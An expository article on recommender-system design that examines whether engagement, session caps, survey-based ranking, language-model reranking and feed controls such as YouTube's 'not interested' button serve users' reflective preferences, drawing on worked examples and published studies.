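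Both changes lengthen the average visit from two items to three. The first raises the user's gain from 4.5 to 9.5, while the second lowers it to 4. A company that measures only the length of visits sees a 50 percent increase in engagement in both tests. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise, but the company still couldn't tell which change had helped users.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only p, engagement peaks where the user's gain reaches zero. In the example, that happens when p is about 0.91 and visits average 11 items. Each increase in p up to that point raises engagement and so looks like an improvement, but any further increase makes the user quit. This fits the familiar case of a very heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

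A company can learn something from users quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use the platform as well as how long they stay. People with better things to do will leave first, so longer visits from fewer people suggest a moreish feed. But this warning comes late, because someone whose gain has fallen from 4.5 to 0.5 still opens the app every day. The model also assumes that users correctly foresee how much they will gain from a visit. Someone who thinks p is 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

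### When engagement is a good guide

Making a feed more moreish can help users, because livelier items may also be more worthwhile. Suppose that, in the example, the value of the first item rises by 2p as the company makes the feed livelier. The user then gains 5 when p is 0, 5.5 when it is 0.5 and 2.3 when it is 0.9. Engagement and welfare rise together at first, but then welfare falls while engagement keeps rising. The length of visits doesn't show when that change happens.

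Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed available is not the best one for users, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may be more moreish, meaning that it makes people want to keep consuming, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

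Engagement is therefore a fairly safe guide if no available content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If α is the highest value of p on offer, and no item's average value differs from some typical value v₀ by more than β, then choosing the most engaging feed costs the user at most

2β × (items seen in the best feed) + α(v₀ + β) / (1 − α)

Suppose that α and β are both 0.1, v₀ is 5.5 and W is 0.5, and that people view two items on the best feed and gain 10 units from it. The most engaging feed then gives them at most about 1 unit less. A library of short lectures might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lectures with car park quarrels probably wouldn't.

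These results assume that each item is a random draw from the same mix and that the feed doesn't change a person's tastes. If people form habits, as the Phone Dashboard experiment suggests, a moreish feed could also make later visits longer.

### What a cap on the session changes

Suppose the user in the example, with p at 0.9, sets a limit of three items. They see the first item for certain, the second with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.81, or 2.71 items on average. The 1.71 extra items take away about 0.9, so the user's gain rises from 0.5 to about 4.1.

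The limit has restored most of the value of the visit, but the feed is unchanged. After each item, the user is still 90 percent likely to want to continue to another, and the system still gains by raising that probability, p. Raising p to 0.95 would increase the average capped visit from 2.71 items to 2.85.

The limit does weaken that incentive. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the visit from 5 items to 10 without the limit, but lengthens it only from 2.44 items to 2.71 with the limit. The digital curfew that Ichihashi and Kim model has a similar effect, even though their users have no system 1.

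But a limit also removes a restraint on the platform, because the user no longer has a reason to quit. Without the cap, the user quits once p passes about 0.91. With it, the worst possible visit has one good item and two wasted ones, which still leaves a gain of 4, so the platform could raise p to 1 without losing this user. A working limit can therefore protect someone from a compulsive feed while making the company less likely to lose users by supplying one.

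The same limit would hurt a person who enjoys every item. The table compares the user in the example with someone whose interest lasts (q = 0.9) and who never keeps going against their will (p = 0).

| | Items seen without cap | Gain without cap | Items seen with cap | Gain with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User whom the feed carries on | 10 | 0.5 | 2.71 | 4.1 |
| User who stays interested | 10 | 50 | 2.71 | 13.6 |

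The two users' visits match in length both before and after the cap, but the cap helps one user and removes nearly three quarters of the other's benefit.

### What a system could learn from limits

Only the first of these two people has a reason to set a limit, so a company can learn something from that choice that it can't learn from the length of their visits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more users add break reminders while a platform is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off. A company could check this in an A/B test by comparing how many people in each group turn on a limit. The setting would be equally hard to find for both groups, so even very low take-up could be informative in a large enough test.

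A break could also test whether users are interested in the content. In the model, a break gives control back to system 2, so interested users continue and those whom system 1 had kept going leave. If many people leave, the content before the break was probably moreish.

This inference depends on whether the break makes people stop and think. TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. A company that assumed the prompt had made them reflect would conclude that they wanted nearly all the time they spent on the app afterward, but the prompt may just have been too weak to interrupt them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that designers need some independent understanding of what a feature does, because they can't get it from the data alone.

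What a limit reveals about a user's preferences can affect the ranking only if engineers include it in the training data. If they leave it out, a session that the limit cut off after three items looks like one the user chose to end, and the model may wrongly rank the third item lower.

Engineers who record that a user reached the limit still have to decide how to interpret it. In the example, 81 percent of visits reach the third item when p is 0.9, compared with 25 percent when p is 0.5. A model that treats reaching the limit as a sign of interest will favour the more compulsive feed.

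Engineers could also record that a user has set a limit, which could help the model predict that user's behaviour more accurately. But if the system still ranks items for engagement, better predictions only help it hold the attention of someone who has trouble stopping. For the limit to benefit the user, engineers would have to change the ranking objective, for example by giving less weight to viewing that the user had tried to prevent.

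A system can learn to suggest breaks purely to increase engagement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) models users with ecologists' equations for predators and prey. In this model, frequent use depletes a person's interest, as foxes deplete rabbits, and interest recovers during a break. The algorithm schedules breaks to maximise interactions over the long run. In simulations based partly on real data, it achieved more engagement than methods that considered only the next response. Users might enjoy these breaks too. But if someone's interest never ran down, a break could only reduce total interactions, so the algorithm would not suggest one, however much the person wanted to stop.

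### The burden of teaching an algorithm

Users might avoid this problem by changing their behaviour so that the data reflects what they want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In this model, system 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses each acceptance or refusal to estimate the user's type.

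Suppose that a woman watches a video of a quarrel for 10 minutes once she starts it, and a bicycle repair lesson for 4. She values the lesson at 5 units and the quarrel at 4. If she accepts every video, an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will offer her only quarrels. It will offer lessons instead if she accepts all of them but fewer than 40 percent of the quarrels, because offering a quarrel then produces less than 4 minutes of viewing on average.

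Her success also depends on other users. If enough of them share her taste, and lessons keep them engaged for long enough, the group's combined refusals outweigh the influence of users who prefer quarrels. The algorithm then recommends lessons from the start, and nobody in her group has to sacrifice much.

If her group is too small, she has to refuse quarrels outright to set herself apart. She loses 4 units on the first refusal and gains 1 unit on each later recommendation, when she gets a lesson instead. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

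horizon > value of lesson / (value of lesson − value of quarrel)

The horizon is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. Here it must exceed 5 ÷ (5 − 4), or 5. If the quarrel were worth 4.5 to her, the horizon would have to exceed 10. A user with a shorter horizon watches every quarrel, and the algorithm keeps recommending them. The people worst affected are therefore those who give little weight to the future, who are also the most likely to regret their scrolling.

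A signal that takes a little effort makes this easier. Suppose she can press a button that takes 0.1 units of effort and brings no direct benefit. People who like quarrels would have no reason to press it, so pressing it distinguishes her from them, and she can go on watching almost 40 percent of the quarrels she sees. Her initial sacrifice falls from 4 units to about 2.5, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

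A daily time limit is a poor substitute for that button because it cuts off lessons and quarrels alike. Real users may also find steering harder than users in the model do. Shirali assumes that users know how much they value each kind of content and that the algorithm has already learned their strategies. The model also leaves out creators, who might respond by making more of whatever the algorithm promotes.

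### Losses when nobody has a self-control problem

Engagement can also mislead a system about people who always choose what they like best. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items at a time to a user, who picks the better one or neither. In the model, popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items appeal enormously to a few people and slightly annoy the rest.

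Suppose a popular item is worth 1 unit on average, and a niche item is worth 99 to one person in a hundred and −1 to everyone else. Each item's value also varies a little at random. If the platform offers two popular items, a typical user picks one of them about 85 percent of the time. Replacing one with a niche item lowers this rate to about 76 percent for people who dislike the niche. The few fans are now almost certain to pick something, but each of their choices still counts as only one choice. When fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item, so it never finds out who the fans are.

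Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that begins by showing one item of each kind and returns to popular items if the user passes over the niche one. For about nine in ten people who dislike the niche, that happens after one try. A platform that gives each future interaction 90 percent of the weight of the one before loses 1.2 percent of its engagement under this policy, while users gain 51 percent in utility. At 99 percent, the loss is 0.12 percent and the gain is 53 percent. A platform that values only the current interaction loses 10.6 percent, so it has good reason not to adopt the policy.

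The size of the gain depends heavily on an assumption in the main version of the model that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them values the niche. Their combined benefit therefore stays large however few they are. The average gain of about 50 percent goes entirely to this small minority, and most users are very slightly worse off. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme differences in taste and a platform that didn't know users' values in advance. In many of these, users still gained a good deal with little loss of engagement.

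A time limit would not help the undiscovered fans, because they don't regret their sessions and may not know that there was anything better to see.

### When showing something better doesn't help

A platform that learned what users value would still have to get them to choose it over other activities. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and the options include activities off the platform.

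In this invented example, the user gives enrichment a weight of a quarter and temptation a weight of three quarters.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Repair contest | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Car park quarrel | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Off the platform: gambling app | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the platform recommends the lesson to someone who would otherwise gamble, they ignore it and gamble. Recommending the contest does them more good because, although it is less enriching than the lesson, it is tempting enough that they choose it over gambling. Adding the quarrel to the list would undo this benefit, because the user would choose the quarrel over the contest. In most models of recommendation, by contrast, an extra option does no harm because the user can ignore it.

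One member of the team had a similar experience with the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia*. It was the first DVD they ordered from Netflix, and they returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where they had few alternatives.

The student who would otherwise be studying would choose even the lesson instead, and would end up 2 units worse off. A system that maximised enrichment would therefore show the student something dull or nothing at all. Here the ranking objective itself favours sending the user away, whereas a time limit has to work against the objective.

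To estimate enrichment, Anwar and colleagues combine choices with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when rating an item than when choosing it. If ratings gave three quarters of the weight to enrichment and one quarter to temptation, the lesson would get 6.5 and the quarrel 3, reversing their order in the choice scores. With both sets of scores and the weights, a system can work out enrichment and temptation separately. In practice, it also has to estimate the weights and ask people how worthwhile their activities off the platform are.

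In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this method produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. But when the alternatives off the platform were worse than the content on it, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept users away from those alternatives.

Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate users' choices and assumed that the ratings reflect only enrichment. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it hasn't yet been tested whether real viewers would be better off. Anwar and colleagues also expect the method to work better on YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than on feeds where seeing a recommendation is almost the same as consuming it.

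### Do the conclusions depend on two systems?

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having a reflective self that takes over whenever an impulsive one loses interest. Nobody has such a self, and the model is open to the objection that Infante and colleagues raised against the idea of an inner rational agent. The figures of 0.5 and 4.1 in the worked example are the valuations of system 2, the reflective self, so someone who denies that the reflective view has special authority can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that the cap made the person better off.

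The problem with A/B tests is less open to objection, because it requires only that something besides the value of the content can lengthen a visit, such as autoplay, habit or a mistaken guess about what comes next. A company that sees longer visits still has to find out what caused them. Anwar and colleagues get similar results without dividing the user in two, by treating temptation as a property of the item. They leave open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, a stated preference or something else.

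Engagement data can also mislead a system when users have no inner conflict. The fans in Besbes and colleagues' model choose consistently and still miss what they would like most. Similarly, a viewer with perfect self-control may sit through all six parts of the instructional video series because that is the only way to learn how to fix the brakes.

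## What happens when a feed is ranked by what users say they want?

If the length of a visit can't show whether a feed is good for someone, the platform can ask them. A stated preference is what a user says they want, in a survey, a setting or a written instruction. Unlike a time limit, it can be used directly to rank posts. Someone who says they are tired of quarrels but keeps replying to them could then be shown fewer of them.

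The preferences people state aren't always the ones they hold on reflection. An answer tapped two seconds after a video ends may be as impulsive as a like, and people may give researchers whichever answer sounds best. It therefore matters both whether people's answers change the feed and whether they are glad of the result.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommender system to predict what people actually wanted to read and another to predict what they would ideally want to read. They trained both on responses from 898 people, who looked at 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each article, participants rated how much they "actually" wanted and would "ideally" want to read it, and said how likely they were to read it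 now or save it for later.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people gave only the read-now and save-for-later answers, for 42 of the posts. From these answers, the actual system predicted which of the remaining ten articles each person would actually most want, and the ideal system predicted which one they would ideally most want. The researchers then randomly assigned people to get the actual system's pick, the ideal system's pick, or a random article. The two systems often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed. For them, the ideal system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual system was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

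| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart (out of 7) | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
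| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Participants chose between the recommended article and one picked at random from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the later ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it.

People found the ideal article less tempting and less fun, but thought it had done them more good. We would expect this if their momentary and reflective preferences conflicted, but their answers may also partly reflect what they think they ought to say. Someone who believes that sensible adults read about pensions may say that they would ideally read such an article, and afterwards that it left them better off, even if they got little from it. The payment figures were hypothetical, and in a pilot study almost half the participants would have paid nothing.

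The gap between the two kinds of preference is probably smaller on an ordinary feed than in the experiment, because the researchers picked the ten articles partly for the size of that gap. The experiment also covered only one recommendation, so it didn't test whether people would keep opening an app full of personal finance tips.

Personalisation helped less with ideal preferences than with actual ones. When the researchers checked their models on the training group, people gave an average ideal rating of 68 out of 100 to the article the model had picked for them. The article with the highest average ideal rating got 65. For actual preferences, the figures were 59 and 52. People's ideals seem to have been more alike than their actual preferences, so a system that recommended the same highly rated article to everyone might have served those ideals nearly as well. Khambatta and colleagues expect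 that companies with more data could predict individual ideals better.

The share of people who chose the recommended article was 23 percent lower with the ideal system, but the amount they said they would pay was 19 percent higher. That is a bad result for a company that relies on advertising, but it might suit one that charges a subscription.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked similar questions about a feed that people already used. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one,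 whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users said they wanted the engagement feed's tweets only slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations overall. They wanted its political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement feed also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and its tweets left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed.

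The researchers then used the answers to simulate a feed. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. These tweets expressed less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than those in the engagement feed.

However, the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Compared with the engagement feed, the new feed also did not measurably improve how readers felt about the other side.

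Whether this counts as a failure depends on the aim. Even after careful thought, people may want to hear less from their political opponents, and a feed that respects this could still be bad for public debate. But answers about single tweets can misrepresent what someone wants from the whole feed, because a person might say no to each tweet from the other side but still say they want to hear from both sides if asked about the overall mix.

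Many tweets had the same score, and the first version of the simulated feed chose between them at random. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

Nobody scrolled through either version, so the audit can't show whether people would have been happier or used Twitter less. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected about half of those. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

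### Adding survey answers to the score

A platform can't ask every user about every post. Instead it asks a small random sample, trains a model on the answers, and predicts what each user would say about each candidate post. It can then add the prediction to the usual sum:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ) + w × P(favourable answer)

In the example of the two videos, the car park quarrel scored 0.52 and the repair lesson 0.20. Suppose the model predicts a 70 percent chance that the user would call the lesson worth their time, and a 30 percent chance for the quarrel. If the survey term has a weight of 1, the lesson scores 0.90 and the quarrel 0.82, so the lesson ranks first. Any weight above 0.8 would also put the lesson first.

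Real predictions are much less certain. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4 percent of the variation. Such a weak model gives nearly every post a middling score. If it predicted 54 percent for the lesson and 46 percent for the quarrel, the survey term would need a weight above 4 to reverse their order, and at that weight the model's mistakes would also move posts up and down the feed.

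The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If heavy users answer surveys twice as often as light users, engineers can count each light user's answer twice. But this correction works only for differences that the platform records, so it can't account for people who swipe the survey away because the video annoyed them. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model designed to reduce such biases. After the model launched on a live platform, reports of content fell by 1.75 percent and dislikes by 2.57 percent.

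Survey wording also affects the answers. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely give less than a 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

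Facebook now uses this method for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests. A small model predicts how a user would answer, mainly from the main ranking system's existing predictions about that user's behaviour. Videos with high predicted scores get a modest boost, and those with low scores move down. When the model identified a video as a true interest, it was right 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for the rules of thumb it replaced.

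In a Meta test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, so Meta did not have to trade engagement for better ratings. But the survey asked how well content matched users' interests, which is a weaker standard than serving their reflective preferences. A man who watches videos of car park quarrels every night, and wishes he didn't, could truthfully answer that they match his interests "a great deal".

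### Which question predicts that people will come back?

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions, collecting between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each in 18 countries. They asked users whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time and, in a new question, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it.

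The researchers used a model to predict who would come back the next day. With only past behaviour and other records, it was right 78 percent of the time. Adding answers to the new question raised this to 83 percent, but answers about interests or "worth your time" made no significant difference.

They then trained a model to predict answers to the new question, and added it to the ranking on a large social media platform. If p is the predicted chance that a user would say they were likely to return, the rule is:

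- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus to the video's score
- if p is below 0.38, subtract an amount proportional to 0.38 − p
- otherwise, leave the score alone

The middle band keeps videos with uncertain predictions from being demoted. But the researchers aimed for only 60 percent precision at the lower threshold, so about two in five demoted videos might have been ones the user would have come back for.

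Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent. At that rate, someone who opens the app ten times a day would open it about one more time a year. Reports of content fell by 1.36 percent and presses of "not interested" by 2.6 percent, which suggests that the feed became a little less annoying.

Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to asking about a reflective preference, but it did not help predict who would return. The question that did help asks for a forecast, so someone who expects to be back at midnight tomorrow against her better judgment should answer "very likely". Answers to the two questions probably agree in most cases, since they were correlated (0.63 within types of content). But a company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts return visits has no reason to prefer the one about value when the answers differ.

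The ranking formula is only one of the places where a company sets an objective. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from the measures companies use to decide whether to launch a change, usually in a test of one or two weeks, and those teams use to judge their work over six to twelve months. These measures typically include views, active users and some indicators of quality. If a company adds survey answers to the formula but keeps only the versions that don't reduce visits, the feed will follow what users say they want only to the extent that doing so doesn't reduce visits.

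Companies can also choose a survey question for the answers they expect it to produce. Cunningham and colleagues cite former employees who said Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may have been a worthwhile aim, but Facebook had chosen it before surveying users.

### Treating a return visit as a sign of value

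Another method looks at when people come back and doesn't ask them anything. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, take the idea of an impulsive and a reflective system from Kleinberg and colleagues. They assume that impulsive viewing draws people back soon and then loses its pull, while worthwhile viewing goes on drawing them back for longer. In their model, the rate at which a user opens the app at time t is:

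λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum covers all past visits, and t′ is the time of each. The user would open the app at rate μ even without the effect of past visits. Each past visit directly triggers an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through lasting value, and both averages depend on what the user saw. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, which is faster than the rate β₂ at which the lasting-value effect fades.

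Suppose time is measured in days, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. An evening of quarrels has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, while an evening of repair lessons has an α₁ of 0.1 and an α₂ of 0.4. Both kinds of evening trigger half an extra visit on average, so a company that only counts visits can't tell them apart.

| Added to the rate of visits per day | After 6 hours | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of quarrels | 0.67 | 0.014 |
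| Evening of repair lessons | 0.46 | 0.054 |

The quarrels bring the user back sooner, but two days later the lessons have nearly four times the effect. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data and certain assumptions, a system can use this difference in timing to estimate each kind of item's lasting value to a user. It then ranks items by that value alone.

The method assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, which fits poorly with a recommender system that learns from every visit. It also needs a great deal of data. One test used more than a million simulated visits by a single user, which would take a real person about 280 years at ten visits a day. A platform would have to pool the records of similar people, as the researchers suggest.

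In simulations, the method achieved the highest value possible. Ranking by engagement achieved little more than half as much when impulse and value conflicted even slightly. But the researchers generated the data from their own model, so the simulations can't show whether real people behave this way.

The method used by Agarwal and colleagues may count habit as lasting value. The Phone Dashboard experiment suggests that time spent on an app today can raise use weeks later, whether or not the person thinks it worthwhile, and the method would treat those later visits as a sign of value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. The method may also underestimate value, since someone who needs a repair lesson twice a year may value it highly and still not come back for months.

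### Giving deliberate actions more weight

The simplest change keeps the usual sum but gives more weight to actions that take some thought. Participants in the workshop reported that bookmarks, follows and long comments tend to be better signs than quick reactions that a user will stay with a platform. Changing which behaviour counts can matter a good deal. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and began counting watch time too. Clicks fell at first, but Cunningham and colleagues note that YouTube reported higher retention in the long run.

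But users can put effort into responding to posts they don't approve of. Replying to the car park quarrel takes more effort than liking the repair lesson, and writing a furious three-paragraph reply takes even more. Giving long comments more weight would push the quarrel further up the feed.

Negative signals are less ambiguous. Facebook tested a ranking that used predictions of when people would dismiss a post, for instance by clicking the X in its corner. People's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3 percent, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 percent less common.

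People seldom tell platforms what they want in their feeds. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Some people also report or block posts to hurt an opponent rather than to improve their own feed, so platforms limit the influence of any one user's signals.

### Reranking a feed with language models

Survey questions offer a few fixed answers, but a user may want something that no survey mentions. A language model can rate posts by how well they fit what a user asks for in ordinary words. It can do this from outside the platform, through a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it.

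Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used a language model to label posts with 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and pleasure. Users set a weight for each value, and a post's score depended on those weights and on how strongly it expressed each value. The researchers showed people two orderings of their own X feed and asked which one reflected their chosen values. Across two experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which one did, though this was harder when they had adjusted several values at once.

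The new order had almost nothing in common with the old one, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. X's ranking evidently did not happen to match these values. But people can recognise their values in a feed and still not be glad, a month later, that they used it.

Nineteen values may also be too few. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered 78 in *Alexandria* and found, in studies with 12 and 257 people, that users' needs varied enough to require a large library. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds from goals that users write themselves rather than from a fixed list.

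But people aren't always good at describing what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that interviewed people about the feed they wanted and pointed out gaps in their descriptions. Participants preferred the resulting Bluesky feeds to ones made from their unaided descriptions. This is some evidence that thinking a preference through produces a better feed than just stating it.

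*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a tool that prompts this kind of thinking while people scroll. Fifteen people used either the full tool or a simpler version on YouTube Shorts for ten days. Both versions let users describe what they wanted to see more of or avoid. The full version also suggested new preferences, asked users about borderline videos and kept adjusting the feed automatically. Its users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for users of the simpler version.

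With the full version, users wanted to see 49.3 percent of the videos in the feed, compared with 20.3 percent with the simpler one. Those videos took up 58.7 percent of watch time, compared with 21.0 percent. So people did watch what they had asked for when the feed showed it. The sample was very small, and these shares don't show whether anyone spent more or less time on YouTube.

Compass got these results partly by simulating engagement, so that YouTube's algorithm would recommend more of what the user had asked for, and partly by inserting and removing videos directly. An engagement-ranked system can therefore deliver what people want on reflection if something translates their wishes into the behaviour it responds to. Here outside software did this, and had to keep doing it because the users' own viewing might otherwise have shifted the feed back towards what it showed before.

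Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest live test of reranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives used language-model classifiers to add or promote content meant to benefit society, such as reliable news or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. They did not rank posts by what users said they wanted.

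Hostility between the parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. These effects are small, but the extension changed feeds only on computers, not phones. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not change. Researchers can evidently alter a feed for months without driving people away, but users won't necessarily like a feed better because it was designed to be good for society.

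### What companies gave up and gained

Companies have good reason not to drop engagement entirely from their ranking formulas. In a 2020 experiment, people whose feeds went back to mostly chronological order spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months. The live platforms that use predicted survey answers add them to the existing score instead of replacing it.

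As with Facebook's notifications, a change that increases use in the long run can reduce it at first. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment, removing some of its quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would have favoured the version that did worse over time. The companies were applying their own standards of quality rather than users' stated preferences, but a short test of a feed based on surveys could mislead in the same way.

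Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms found at least one survey model associated with higher long-term retention, though they knew of no clear public evidence for this link. The two later tests at Meta provide some evidence, but only over short periods. It is harder to show that users benefit. Better ratings for individual videos rarely lead to a detectable rise in satisfaction with the whole platform, and changes to ranking usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

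Neither of Meta's tests produced a conflict between what users said and how much they used the app, so the tests don't show which the company would have put first. Suppose a better feed gave a man the repair lesson he wanted in five minutes, and he then went to bed instead of scrolling for an hour. He might give the lesson the highest rating, but he would lower average time spent and perhaps average visits. A company that wanted to serve him would have to decide before the test that a drop like this could count as a success.

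## Do controls over the feed let users steer the recommender?

Feed controls let users steer the recommender to some extent, but often only while they keep using them. Users can object whenever they see something they don't want, whereas the platform decides when to show them a survey. Controls also act on content, so unlike a time limit, they can treat car park quarrels differently from repair lessons.

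### How a control enters the ranking

A control can remove posts before the software scores them, change their scores, or add to the records the model learns from. In the earlier example, the quarrel scored 0.52 and the repair lesson scored 0.20.

A filter removes the quarrel video from the list of candidates, so its score no longer matters. TikTok's keyword filters work roughly like this. But they can only remove videos they recognise, so a filter for the word "argument" may miss a quarrel captioned "wait for the end".

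A topic setting can act as a weight on the scores that rank a feed. If a user asks for fewer quarrels and the software halves their scores, a quarrel that scored 0.52 drops to 0.26 and still ranks first, ahead of a lesson that scored about 0.20. The software would have to cut the quarrel's score by about 62 percent to put the lesson ahead. A user who sees no change can't tell whether the setting is too weak or does nothing.

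Pressing "not interested" can train the model to predict whether the user will press the button on similar videos, and the formula subtracts points based on that prediction. Suppose a press has a weight of −20 and the model predicts a 2 percent chance of one on the quarrel. The quarrel's score then drops by 0.40 to 0.12. But if the user replies to the next few quarrels anyway, the predicted chance of a reply may rise from 6 to 12 percent. That adds 0.30, which raises the score to 0.42 and returns the quarrel to first place.

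Platforms can combine these methods. According to Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, when someone presses "not interested", the system will "attempt to filter out similar content". It also predicts whether a user would click "Interested" if asked, based partly on behaviour such as which videos they have saved and which authors they have skipped.

A reset clears the personal history used to make the predictions but doesn't change the formula, so the feed starts learning again from whatever the user does next. A non-personalised feed doesn't use personal predictions.

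### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest independent test of such controls. For its report *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data about their use of YouTube. A companion page, *Meager and inadequate*, describes the experiment, in which a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Random assignment determined whether a click sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing.

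Research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos, each pairing a rejected video with one YouTube recommended later. They counted the recommendation as bad if the two were too similar. Even the most effective control prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations.

In August 2022, Liu, Wu and Resnick tested the same controls with automated accounts and got a very different result for "not interested" (*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, 2023). Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic by a single method. The table compares their results with the Mozilla results that Engadget reported.

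| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
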